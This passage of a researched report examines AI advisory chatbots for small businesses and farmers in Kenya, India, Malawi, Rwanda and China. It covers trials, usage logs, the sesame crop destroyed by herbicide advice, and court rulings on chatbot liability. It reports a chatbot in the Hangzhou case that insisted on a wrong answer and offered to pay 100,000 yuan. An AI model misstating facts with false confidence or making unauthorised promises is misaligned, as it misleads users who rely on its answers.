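This owner compared the advice with what they already knew about the business and tried it on a small scale. Those two kinds of checking work best without written sources. The milk seller also tested yogurt, but the most dangerous part of the advice was the pricing, and checking that required a calculation. These conversations are only examples. The two owners asked questions differently, but the researchers found no such difference between the groups as a whole.

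### The earlier explanation

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued instead that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. One owner wrote that a beauty shop had once outsold every other nearby but was now almost last. Another, with an easier problem, had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding a food business. Perhaps no adviser could save a failing shop whose owner has no money to invest.

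The researchers measured difficulty by using software to compare each question with two invented ones, one from a business in serious trouble and one from a business with few problems. Low performers' questions were slightly closer to the one from the troubled business, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10 when each owner counted once). Later versions of the study replaced this explanation with the one about choosing generic advice.

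Both explanations came from reading the messages and survey answers after the trial, so neither is as well supported as the results on profits. Both could be partly right. An owner who is losing customers has a strong reason to cut prices and may also have the least profit to give up. If hard problems are the cause, the assistant should recognise a business in trouble and refer the owner to someone who can help. If generic advice is the cause, it should find out what the owner pays for her stock before it suggests a discount.

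### What the losses mean for people who can't check answers

All participants in Kenya could read and type messages, and about 90% had at least started college, so the low performers were not people with low literacy. An owner can be a low performer because of a bad location, a new competitor or a lack of money for stock. More than a third of participants said they used ChatGPT every week before the trial, though the researchers' later article says that 80% had never used it or a similar tool. Otis and colleagues didn't report results by education, and they could have learned little from doing so because only about 30 owners in each half of the trial had never been to college.

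The trial shows that people can lose money by following an assistant's advice even when they can read its answers and go back to them later. It therefore can't show how much a vendor who can't read would lose.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may ask better questions and give more specific advice. But some of the problem came from how the researchers set up the assistant. Its instructions required it to suggest several strategies each time, so the owner always had to choose between them. When one owner asked how to earn more from a cafeteria, the assistant asked about its size, location and competition, but then listed five generic strategies without waiting for the reply. A better model with the same instructions might still do this.

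Fact-checking would probably not have prevented the losses, because generic advice can be true. Discounts do attract customers in many shops. The standard list of good business practices in the researchers' own survey included attracting customers with special offers and advertising "in any form". A reviewer who checked the milk seller's answer against that list would have approved of the discounts. The reviewer would have needed to know the seller's costs and prices to see the problem.

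This also makes appropriate reliance harder to define. If the assistant gives the wrong cost for a loan, the answer is wrong for everyone who takes that loan, but a suggestion to cut prices by 10% may be right for one shop and wrong for the shop next door. The general warning at the start didn't prevent the losses. It may have made them smaller, but the trial can't show whether it did, because everyone with the assistant received it.

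If many shops used the same assistant, price cuts could do more damage. A single shop that lowers its prices may win customers from its neighbours, but if they all cut prices, they may all earn less. Otis and colleagues mention this possibility and the opposite one, that good practices would spread. Their participants were scattered across Kenya, so the trial couldn't test either.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access" and that human coaches may help supply it. He estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once it is built, and thinks that a few changes could make it benefit the great majority of users. No published trial has yet tested those changes.

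### Recorded rules of thumb

A simpler alternative is to send every owner the same few rules in a recorded phone message, which an expert can check once before it goes out. The Kenyan assistant produced 4,207 different suggestions in about two months, far too many for an expert to check cheaply against each owner's circumstances.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Rules of Thumb* describes a trial of this approach with 2,391 microentrepreneurs in Bangalore and Indore, India. They included shopkeepers, tailors and market traders, and all had business loans of 50,000 to 200,000 rupees. For 41 weeks, a randomly chosen half received a weekly call with a simple rule about managing money, followed by a reminder at the end of the week.

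According to preliminary results from 2016, the calls had no significant effect on business practices, sales or profits. Most people (83%) picked up, but on average they heard only 48% of the messages. Those who listened to more than half increased their sales and took less cash out of the business for personal use. But people who listen to 41 weeks of financial advice may be unusually diligent, so their sales might have grown without the calls.

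*Heuristics on Call* (Cole, Joshi and Schoar, 2024) reports a second trial, in India and the Philippines, for which the researchers revised the messages. The new messages were episodes of a soap opera in which a successful businesswoman gave advice on keeping business and household money apart, selling on credit, managing stock and choosing suppliers. One rule was that owners should pay themselves a fixed weekly salary. Only 35% of the Indian participants had finished high school, so they resembled users of local-language assistants more closely than the Kenyan owners did.

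This time the calls improved business practices, by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations. They still had no detectable effect on sales or profits, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful gain or loss. The airtime cost a little over $2 per person in India and about $15 in the Philippines.

Rules like these are also less risky than a price cut. An owner who keeps her business money in a separate tin for a month and finds that it doesn't help has lost very little. But a mistake in a recording reaches everyone who hears it, as with the wrong late fee in the Malawian phone lesson. Owners also can't ask a recording about a particular loan, and the milk seller can't ask it what to do about the supplier's new price. These trials don't show whether recorded rules work better than an AI assistant, because the countries, participants and measures of success all differed.

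### Trials still in progress

A trial in Tanzania compares the two approaches directly, and in spoken Kiswahili. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes 3,000 business owners and people hoping to start a business, all users of a free IVR service called Elimika ("to learn"). Shreya Bhattacharya, Philip Roessler and Julieth Tibanywana, who run the trial, randomly divided them into four groups of 750:

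| Group | What it received |
|---|---|
| Control | Neither service |
| Lessons | Five recorded, dramatised lessons on loans, borrowing and using a phone for business |
| Assistant | AVA ("Ask Viamo Anything"), an AI assistant that answers spoken questions, with five free calls a month for six months |
| Both | The lessons and the assistant |

The fourth group will be less informative than planned because the assistant's position in the phone menu made it hard to reach. The main comparisons are therefore among the lessons, assistant and control groups.

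Afterwards, interviewers will call as many as 1,200 of the 1,757 participants who agreed to a follow-up call. They will ask about recent loans, knowledge of loan terms, confidence in running a business and where people go for advice. One question tests whether people know the typical fee on a merchant loan. The researchers expect the lessons to improve knowledge more than the assistant does, but the assistant to raise confidence more. If they are right, the assistant may put users at risk, because people who feel more confident without knowing more may be more willing to act on a wrong answer.

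The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026, so results are unlikely before 2027. With about 300 interviews per group, it can reliably detect effects as small as 0.23 standard deviations between one service and the control group. It would probably miss a loss as small as the 0.09 found among Kenya's low performers. The researchers treat effects on income as exploratory because the study period is short. The planned outcomes include how useful and trustworthy people find AVA, but not how often its answers are right.

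A smaller trial in rural Punjab, Pakistan, is designed for women who can't read. J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a WhatsApp voice assistant that speaks Urdu and Punjabi. It uses RAG with a collection its builders are creating with a local development organisation. The researchers plan to divide 200 women into four groups of 50, which will get business advice, emotional support, both or neither. They will then look at the women's decisions, profits and well-being.

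In its summary, J-PAL argues that these women are held back by a lack of information and confidence, not ability, since the median business takes in $71 while some take in over $1,000. The Kenyan results are a reason to be careful with that argument, because owners there who were already doing badly lost money when they got more information. The Pakistani pilot, which is meant to prepare for a larger trial, is too small to show whether the same thing happens. With 50 women in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.56 standard deviations, roughly six times the Kenyan loss.

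The trial most like the Kenyan one is in Kampala, Uganda. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of 332 small business owners, half of whom received a language model customised to help them understand their market and attract customers. They had access for a year, until 15 November 2026, so the trial can show whether early losses fade or grow. It will measure business practices, sales and profits, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. But it has only about half as many participants as the Kenyan trial. If the researchers split the owners with and without the tool into halves by earlier performance, each of the four groups will have about 83 owners.

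Another trial is testing an AI adviser for informal businesses in Indonesia, with a final survey planned for 2027 (Cirera, 2026, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*). A trial in Chile is testing a short course that teaches microentrepreneurs to use AI. GiveDirectly (2026) says in *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* that it will compare cash payments alone with cash plus a chatbot. As of early December 2026, none of these trials seems to have published results on sales or profits.

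## What deployed advisory services record

More than a million farmers use local-language assistants. The organisations behind these services log users' questions, collect ratings, and run surveys and focus groups. Their records show fairly well who uses a service and what users dislike about it, but very little about how often the answers are wrong.

### What farmers think of the answers

The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed over 800 users of the AIEP services in Kenya and Bihar, 38% of them women. Farmers rated how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less. Collis and colleagues report an average score of about 60 for the AIEP services, compared with 60 Decibels' benchmarks for digital farm services of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores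 than men.

Of the farmers 60 Decibels surveyed, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. The share among all smallholders is probably higher, because 30% of the people surveyed had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification. For example, if 19% of these graduates and 39% of everyone else had trouble, the total would be 33%, but it would rise to 38% in a population with only 5% graduates. Neither total includes farmers who misunderstood without knowing it. Someone who heard "a capful" when the assistant said "half a capful" would probably tell an interviewer that the answer was clear.

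Farmers who wouldn't recommend a service complained mainly that its information was incomplete or not relevant enough. Among those who hadn't applied the advice, half said they couldn't get the inputs or couldn't afford to act. These farmers may have left good advice unused as well as bad, so the share of advice that goes unused doesn't show how well farmers judge it.

Other surveys have the same limitation. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, by 60 Decibels, covers 450 Kenyan users of Digital Green's FarmerChat app, most of whom were new to digital advice and trusted what the AI told them. IndiaAI, an Indian government programme, cites an evaluation by the research organisation IDinsight in which 60% of FarmerChat users acted on the app's advice, mostly about pests, fertiliser and livestock. That figure includes anyone who acted on a wrong answer. In Ghana, most of the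 36 farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* estimated that the service had saved most of their crop, but a farmer without an untreated plot for comparison can't be sure what she would have lost.

### What FarmerChat's logs count

FarmerChat has grown quickly. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,805 users in Kenya, who had sent over 225,500 questions in about a year. By early 2026 the app had passed a million downloads and 10 million questions worldwide, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*.

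In the 2024 study, the service answered about 75% of questions. In 66% of the cases where it gave no answer, the reason was that its documents didn't contain enough information. These gaps do relatively little harm, because a farmer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

Digital Green also used a language model to compare over 1,000 answers with the passages the system had retrieved. Nearly 80% agreed closely with their passages, about 10% agreed partly and about 10% hardly agreed at all. One answer about the wrong coffee disease scored zero. This check catches invented claims, but an answer that repeats outdated advice from a passage, or advice meant for another region, would get the top score. The service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, so the current figures are probably better.

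A 30-year-old lead farmer (a farmer who passes advice on to neighbours) told the researchers that "the answers are 100% correct". She preferred FarmerChat to a search engine, which gave her ten conflicting answers. A single answer is easier to use, but it hides the disagreement that might have made her suspicious.

Another lead farmer, aged 55, asked for less mathematics because some farmers had never been to school. Digital Green measured how easy its answers were to read with a standard formula based only on the length of words and sentences. "Use 50 kg per acre" would be rated easy to read, but a farmer with a third of an acre still has to work out that she needs about 17 kg.

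Many users tried the advice on a small part of their land before they trusted it or passed it on. But the researchers chose active users, who sent at least two questions a week, for the January 2024 focus groups, so farmers who had given up on the app after getting bad advice were unlikely to be included.

Rural 21 reports early observations from IFPRI's newer user tests, which also review the answers for technical accuracy. Voice matters most to farmers with less schooling, and women benefit when other users help them get started. Farmers trust the advice more when it matches their own experience and what other advisers have told them. IFPRI is also leading a randomised trial of FarmerChat in Kenya that will measure farmers' knowledge, productivity and income. The trial runs until March 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025).

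### Wrong doses in a Telugu voice agent

Developers sometimes find errors that users would be unlikely to report. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes a phone service that the Indian start-up Farm Vaidya built for Telugu-speaking farmers, with IFPRI as technical adviser. Open-source speech recognisers had error rates of 50% or more on farmers' speech because of dialect, slang and noise. Farmers also used local names for crops and pests that appeared in no textbook or dataset. Farm Vaidya's staff went from village to village and collected more than 5,000 of these terms.

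Even when Farm Vaidya's system understood the question, it sometimes gave a wrong dose, left out part of the answer or failed to ask for information it needed. The company restricted the system's sources to verified advice from universities and the government, and rewrote its instructions so that it would ask questions before answering. Farmers told the company that even correct answers sounded unnatural, which any listener can notice, but they could report a wrong dose only if they knew the right one.

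The company then tested the service in more than 5,000 minutes of live calls. Babu and Ramadugo give no figure for how often its doses are still wrong, but they call for mandatory transparency and independent audits of AI models used in farming, which is notable because one of them runs Farm Vaidya.

### Public services in India

India's government runs a voice chatbot called Kisan e-Mitra ("farmer's e-friend"). According to a government reply to the Parliament of India, it answers questions in 11 regional languages about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays farmers cash. Wrong answers to most of these questions are less dangerous than wrong answers about sprays. A farmer wrongly told that her payment has arrived can check with her bank, but one wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply.

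The published figures for Kisan e-Mitra are counts of questions. The government's Press Information Bureau reports more than 9.3 million by December 2025, and over 8,000 a day. Agri Times' *Govt Deploys AI-Powered Kisan e-Mitra and IoT Systems to Boost Crop Productivity* (2025) reports that the total had already passed 9.2 million in April 2025. At 8,000 a day, the total should have grown by almost two million by December, but the two reported totals differ by only about 100,000. Either use had dropped sharply or one of the figures was out of date. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because a farmer who repeats her question twice after the system misrecognizes it adds three to the total.

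Bharat-VISTAAR, a newer government service, has a much wider scope. It launched on 17 February 2026 with a budget of 1.5 billion rupees, and offers crop advice and information on ten government schemes by phone, app and website, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* (2026). Farmers with basic phones can call a helpline and talk to the AI in Hindi or English. In November 2026 the state of Telangana moved to offer the service in Telugu, according to the news outlet Andhrajyothy.

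The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* questions whether Bharat-VISTAAR's data are credible, who is accountable for its advice and how it will deal with market risk. Market risk matters more for a service meant to reach 145 million farmers. If it recommends onions to enough of them, the price may collapse, even though the same advice would be fine for a single farmer. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of either Indian service.

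### A human helper in Malawi

In Malawi, where about 30% of people can't read or write, the non-profit Opportunity International runs a WhatsApp assistant called Ulangizi ("advisor" in Chichewa). It accepts text, voice notes and photos of diseased crops. Few farmers have smartphones, so trained farmer support agents bring the app to them. In Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025), the non-profit's country director calls one of these agents, Patrick Napanja, the "human in the loop".

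Napanja can read an answer aloud, notice when the app has misunderstood a question and repeat the advice as often as a farmer needs. He may be less able to catch a wrong dose. He told the reporter that he used to struggle with some farming questions and now looks them up in the app, so on those questions he depends on the same source as the farmer.

Ulangizi's best-known user is Alex Maere, who lost nearly all his maize to a cyclone in 2023. iAfrica reports that he followed the chatbot's advice to plant potatoes alongside maize and cassava, and earned more than $800 in a year. The advice may well have been good, but his income might have recovered without it. Opportunity International tested the chatbot with 150 users in early 2024. Like the Indian services, it seems to have had no independent evaluation.

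### Questions from cash recipients in Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to people in extreme poverty, offered a chatbot alongside its payments of about $1,000 in rural Rwanda. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT through WhatsApp, and people could ask it anything. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 interactions from 832 people between November 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 25 per person. The total includes photos and menu taps as well as questions.

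People asked about the payments, but they also asked "What business has quick profits?", "Why does my child cough at night?" and how to buy livestock without being cheated by traders. Some valued the chatbot because it was private and wouldn't judge them. That privacy also makes wrong answers harder to catch, because someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage to avoid talking to her neighbours won't ask them to check its reply.

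The chatbot was weakest in the areas these users needed most. Language models handled Kinyarwanda inconsistently, and voice features were slow and unreliable, although people who read little mainly use voice notes. The models also covered the capital, Kigali, much better than villages, so the chatbot may have had little reliable information when someone asked where to find markets outside her community.

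GiveDirectly instructed the chatbot to respond to dangerous topics only by telling people to ring its call centre. It also flags messages about self-harm or abuse to staff, who can contact the person directly. This works for subjects that are easy to recognise as dangerous, but a bad business plan can look harmless. When GiveDirectly described the pilot on an online forum, a reader put the question about quick profits to Claude, which suggested poultry, and pointed out that poultry could be a huge liability without disease treatment, proper housing and protection from theft. GiveDirectly answered that it had tested questions like these and that any that raised a red flag lead to the call centre, but it is unclear whether a plan to buy hens would raise one.

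GiveDirectly also describes Latifah, a recipient who invested $300 in her farm and now makes $30 a week instead of $5. When another reader doubted the $30 weekly profit, GiveDirectly confirmed that Latifah had reported the figure herself. GiveDirectly isn't yet collecting detailed economic data, but it writes that "'People like it' is not enough" and that it won't expand the chatbot unless recipients do measurably better economically.

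### Voice banking and complaints

Some financial services use similar technology without giving advice. Ujjivan, an Indian bank that lends to groups of women, has an app with spoken labels and large pictures. In ThePrint's *‘Mujhe EMI bharna hai’*, a customer says the title phrase, "I want to pay my loan instalment", and the app opens the payment screen. If it opens the wrong screen, he can see the mistake, because the payment icon shows a woman handing cash to a loan officer.

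The bank measures success by how often customers log in, which has risen from once every six months to once or twice a month. This is a reasonable measure for a payment app, where customers usually know what they want to do. It will be less suitable if the bank reaches its goal of letting customers invest by talking to the app. Navana.ai, the company behind Ujjivan's voice technology, also supplies a bot to the lender Bajaj Finserv that closes personal loans worth 1.5 billion rupees a month. That figure measures sales, and some borrowers might have been better off without a loan.

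The Philippine central bank has a chatbot called BOB that accepts complaints about financial companies in English, Filipino and a mixture of the two, but doesn't give financial advice. Better Than Cash Alliance's *How to Build Trust When Using Generative AI & Chatbots* reports that BOB handled about 87% of the 43,115 complaints in 2023, and that one study found it can categorise 74% of complaints. A similar complaints line for AI advice would be useful, but only people who had noticed a problem would use it. A tenant would learn of a missing rent payment when the landlord called, but a farmer who sprayed a healthy crop might not find out that the advice was wrong.

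### Why ratings can't measure correctness

When a farmer presses thumbs-up, she is mostly rating what she can perceive, such as whether the answer was clear, quick, polite and affordable. Errors lower the rating only when she notices them. Suppose two services have the following records, users notice one error in five, and they press thumbs-down only for an error they notice or an answer they can't understand. (All figures are invented.)

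| Share of all answers | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 0.4% | 2% |
| Hard to understand | 5% | 1% |
| Thumbs-down (if no answer is counted twice) | 5.4% | 3% |

Service B is wrong five times as often, but it gets better ratings. If its operator uses the ratings to decide what to improve, it will make the answers even clearer and leave most of the errors. Digital Green uses ratings from farmers to choose which content to improve, though its staff also review conversation logs.

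The problem is worse because a farmer rates a planting date within seconds of hearing it, before seeing how the crop does. A survey after the harvest would capture more, but good rain could make bad advice look right.

Repeat use has causes other than good answers. Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, subsidised data for some FarmerChat users, who sent nearly 1.2 times as many messages as other users, according to CGAP's *Beyond Chat*. The lower price is the likely reason. When Digital Green added buttons with suggested follow-up questions, the buttons accounted for over 45% of interactions at peak times. Low use is also ambiguous, because a farmer may stop asking after the app's advice ruins her crop or after it solves her problem.

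If farmers trust advice more when it matches their experience, that is partly a good sign, since experienced farmers reject some bad advice. But a farmer who has always used too much insecticide will also trust an assistant more if it recommends the same amount.

Ratings are still worth collecting because they can show that people don't understand the answers, can't afford what the assistant recommends or can't get the voice feature to work. Digital Green and GiveDirectly both learned about such problems by listening to users. A sudden drop in ratings for one crop or language is also a good reason to have an expert review those answers.

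### Finding wrong answers that people followed

Rain forecasts are the easiest advice to check because rain gauges later show whether each one was right. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers by text message, and the Press Information Bureau reports that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers changed their sowing or land preparation as a result. Combining the survey responses with rain gauge records would give an estimate of how many farmers changed their plans because of a wrong forecast.

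A conversation about a spray takes more work, because nobody learns what the farmer did unless they ask. The service would have to link several records about the same answer:

| Record | Example for a question about a spray |
|---|---|
| What she asked | The recording, her crop, its growth stage and her district |
| What she heard | The spoken answer, the retrieved passage and the model version |
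| What she did | The product, amount and date, from a call a few days later |
| Whether the answer was right | An agronomist's verdict |
| What happened | Crop damage, illness and money spent |

The agronomist should listen to the original recording, because a wrong answer would look right if "mushrooms" had been transcribed as "mosquitoes". She should also judge the answer before she learns how the crop did, so that she doesn't mark down good advice because of a drought. A scoring system such as DG-EVAL could flag contradictions for her to examine first.

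The caller should ask the farmer what she sprayed and how much, not whether she followed the advice, because a farmer who misheard the dose will honestly say she followed it. The calls should also include people who have stopped using the service.

No operator could do this for every answer, but a random sample would be enough to estimate the rate. If the agronomist checks 300 answers and finds none that was both wrong and followed, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/300). For a service that answers 8,000 questions a day, a 1% rate would still mean 80 people a day following wrong answers. It would make sense to sample more heavily from questions about pesticides and loans, then adjust for this when estimating the overall rate.

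Several services already have some of these records. AIEP's systems can store the transcript and the retrieved passage. IFPRI's tests of FarmerChat combine surveys, usage data and a review of the answers. If IFPRI links all three for the same farmers, it could count the wrong answers that farmers followed. GiveDirectly can read conversations and phone the users, but it anonymises the messages before analysing them, to protect the privacy that users value. To ask a user what she did with a particular answer, it would need her consent to keep her phone number linked to that conversation.

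## A reported case of harm: the sesame farmer in Chuzhou

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui province, eastern China, sprayed his sesame with a mixture of chemicals that a chatbot had recommended. By the next day, the seedlings on all 150 mu (10 hectares) had withered. News reports put his loss at about 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000.

### How he came to spray fomesafen

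The fullest account is *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (凤凰网安徽, 2026), a Litchi News report republished by the news site Phoenix Anhui. Wu said he had been using the AI for more than a year and asked it everything, including when to spray and fertilise. He was doubtful at first, but the answers seemed thorough, and in time he followed them completely.

On 10 July he asked about weeds in his rice paddy, then about killing the weeds and pests in his sesame together, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. When he added that he wanted to spray by drone, the chatbot wrote a full plan for "a hundred mu of sesame". It recommended two herbicides and two insecticides, and some English-language reports garbled all four names:

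| Chemical | What it kills | Garbled name |
|---|---|---|
| Haloxyfop-P-methyl | Grasses | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" |
| Fomesafen | Broadleaf weeds | "flusulfasulfaether" |
| Thiamethoxam | Insects | "thiamethoxazine" |
| Emamectin benzoate | Insects | "methyl salt" |

These versions appear in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, which relied on a machine translation. TechSpot then identified "flusulfasulfaether" as flufenacet, a different herbicide. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, reported 150 mu as 150 acres, six times the real area.

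Fomesafen is the more important of the two herbicides here because farmers use it to kill broadleaf weeds in soybeans, and sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. A technician told Litchi News that farmers can use it on some other crops, but only by spraying the weeds directly, never the whole field. The combination would make more sense for soybeans, so the chatbot may have given Wu a mix meant for soybeans. The company hasn't said where the recommendation came from.

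百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), from a television channel in Guizhou province, identifies the chatbot as Doubao, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as unconfirmed. The reporter from Litchi News looked through Wu's conversation with the chatbot, but nobody seems to have published the full conversation, the doses he used or a laboratory test of the plants. Most of the many articles about the case repeat Litchi News, so they add little evidence. Even so, fomesafen is a very plausible reason for a sesame field to die overnight.

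The case does not show how often this happens. *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), claims that such incidents are not isolated but gives no other examples. Wu's story was also unusually easy to report, because the damage was large, quick and visible, and he had a written record of the advice. A trader who pays too much for a loan because of a wrong answer has no visible damage to show a journalist.

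### The checks he could have made

The reports don't state how well Wu reads or whether he typed or spoke his questions. They do describe several ways he could have found the error, most of which would have taken little effort.

His experience was no help because the earlier questions he mentions were mostly routine questions about timing, as in the example of fifty correct answers. Suppose that a phone call to an adviser would have cost him 50 yuan in time and trouble, and that the adviser would have caught four in five such errors. With 150,000 yuan at stake, the call was worth making if the chance of a disastrous answer was above 50 / (0.8 × 150,000), or about one in 2,400. To be reasonably sure that the chance was lower than that, Wu would have needed about 7,200 correct answers in a row to questions as hazardous as this one, or nearly 20 a day for a year.

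Wu could have called 12316, Anhui province's public advice line for farmers. After the crop died, staff there told a reporter who called from an Anhui television programme that the line's agronomists answer questions about choosing pesticides, and that technicians based in the townships can visit a field. The reports don't mention whether Wu knew about the line, or how long he would have waited for an answer in July.

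A dealer could have warned him too. Litchi News consulted one near Wu's farm, who knew that fomesafen was for soybeans and not for sesame. That dealer would have had little reason to keep quiet, since he could have sold Wu a different herbicide. It is unclear where Wu bought the fomesafen or whether the seller asked what he was growing.

The label was probably harder to use than it sounds. 农博网's *氟磺胺草醚20%（乳油）* (2012), an old online listing for one fomesafen product, gives some idea of what such a label contains, though Wu's may have been different. It names soybean fields as the place to use the product and lists ten sensitive crops, including sunflower, wheat and oilseed rape but not sesame. A farmer who didn't find sesame among the warnings might conclude that the spray was safe for it, unless he knew that a herbicide is meant only for the crops its label approves. The listing also warns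 that fomesafen stays active for a long time and that farmers must choose the next crop carefully, so Wu may also have had losses with later crops.

A small trial would have required no reading. If the farmer had sprayed one mu and waited a day, he would have lost about 1,000 yuan, his average loss per mu, plus the cost of a second drone flight, and saved the other 149 mu. But few farming mistakes show up so fast, and a one-day trial would not have revealed the harm from a chemical that takes two weeks to damage a crop.

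He could also have questioned the chatbot itself. When he asked it afterwards why the seedlings had died, it answered that the fomesafen had killed them. It might have warned him about the fomesafen a day earlier if he had asked whether any of the four chemicals could harm sesame. But without the strong hint that the crop had died, it might have said the plan was safe.

Wu had no reason to try any of this unless he doubted the answer, and by July he had stopped doubting.

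### The notice he never saw

A line in small type at the top of the conversation warned that AI-generated content may be wrong and should be verified. Wu said he had never noticed it. He also said that one sentence telling him to be careful, in the answer itself, would have prevented the loss.

He may be right, but people who have just lost a crop tend to overestimate how carefully they would have listened to a warning. A clear warning at the start didn't prevent the losses in the Kenyan business trial.

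The notice was also the same for every question. It appeared above advice on when to fertilise and above a mixture of four chemicals, so even a farmer who read it every day would not have learned which answers to check.

A more useful warning would depend on the kind of answer. For example, whenever a reply names a herbicide, the software could add, "Before you spray, make sure the label names your crop." The software would only have to detect the herbicide's name, so the warning would appear even when the model is wrong about which crops the herbicide kills. On a phone line, the assistant would have to say the warning aloud, and a caller who can't read the label would have to ask the dealer to read it to her.

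Much of the Chinese coverage told users to be more careful. 深圳新闻网's *农户误信AI建议150亩芝麻全毁* (2026) carries a message from the state broadcaster CCTV urging people to verify, verify and verify again when lives or safety are involved. That is good advice for people who have a way to verify, but, like the notice at the top of the chat, it does little for a farmer who can't read a label.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

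So far Wu seems to have borne the whole loss. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that a customer service representative said the AI had no knowledge base of its own and relied on public information from the internet. The company registered his loss and promised to look for the source of the error. An Anhui television report of 2 August, 安徽视讯's *ai支招除草致150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), says that nothing further had happened. Coverage later that month mentions no compensation.

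Public information about pesticides can be badly muddled. The fomesafen listing described above names ten weeds under "suitable crops". Nothing suggests that the chatbot used this page, but an AI that compiles its answers from the open web will come across many like it.

*AI瞎支招大爷150亩芝麻全枯萎* (2026), a report by the Shandong broadcaster 闪电新闻, raised the question of whether a small-print reminder lets a company avoid liability. The closest Chinese ruling suggests that a notice helps the company a good deal, though perhaps not in a case like Wu's.

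*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes that ruling in detail. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

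The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, because an AI can't make legal commitments. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but a service provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, that its information is not usually very dangerous, and that the company has limited control over what it writes. The court also worried that stricter liability would hold back the industry.

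To avoid being at fault, a provider has three duties:

- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a direct, immediate warning in particular situations where major interests are at stake.
- It must use the industry's usual methods of making answers more accurate, such as RAG.

The court found no fault because the company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used RAG. The user had also failed to prove any loss. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) also lists the reminders to users among the reasons the company won.

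Wu would have a stronger case than the Hangzhou user, who complained of a missed opportunity and some extra costs. The court treated those losses as purely economic harm, so it could not infer from the harm alone that the company had acted unlawfully. Wu lost plants that belonged to him, and he has a record of the conversation and technicians who can explain why the sesame died. He would still have to show that the company was at fault, and the company could reply that he ignored both its notice and the label.

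The outcome might depend on the direct warning that the second duty requires. A herbicide mixture for a farmer's whole sesame crop seems to put major interests at stake, and a small line at the top of the screen is hardly a direct and immediate warning. However, the court did not mention farm chemicals, and other Chinese courts don't have to follow its ruling. The third duty might not help Wu at all, because a company can use RAG, as the industry does, and still retrieve a soybean herbicide mixture for a sesame field.

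A court in Munich took a stricter view in June 2026. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Google argued that readers could check the sources through the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, ruled that the summaries were Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop spreading the claims. They also observed that nothing had told readers the content might be unreliable, so a prominent notice might have helped Google's defence. Google said it would appeal. The ruling may be of little use to a farmer, because the publishers were complaining about what an AI had written about them, not about advice they had followed.

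Neither court considered users who can't read the notice. The Guizhou channel's report advises farmers to keep a record of the advice and a list of the chemicals they use, in case they need to make a claim. Wu could keep the advice because his chat was on his phone. A woman who hears the same plan over IVR has no copy, and could prove what she was told only if the operator kept the recording and gave it to her.

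Some of the Hangzhou court's reasons also apply less well to a service built for farmers. Such a service has a specific purpose, its pesticide answers can obviously be dangerous, and tests such as Digital Green's show that a quality standard is possible. A court could reasonably expect more of its operator than of a general chatbot's. But an operator that had to pay for every dead crop might refuse all questions about sprays, and many of its users have no other adviser. A refusal would be less likely if the operator had to pay only when it skipped an inexpensive precaution, such as checking whether the farmer's crop is on each herbicide's label. That rule would probably have covered Wu's loss.

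## Design studies: interfaces that help users check for themselves

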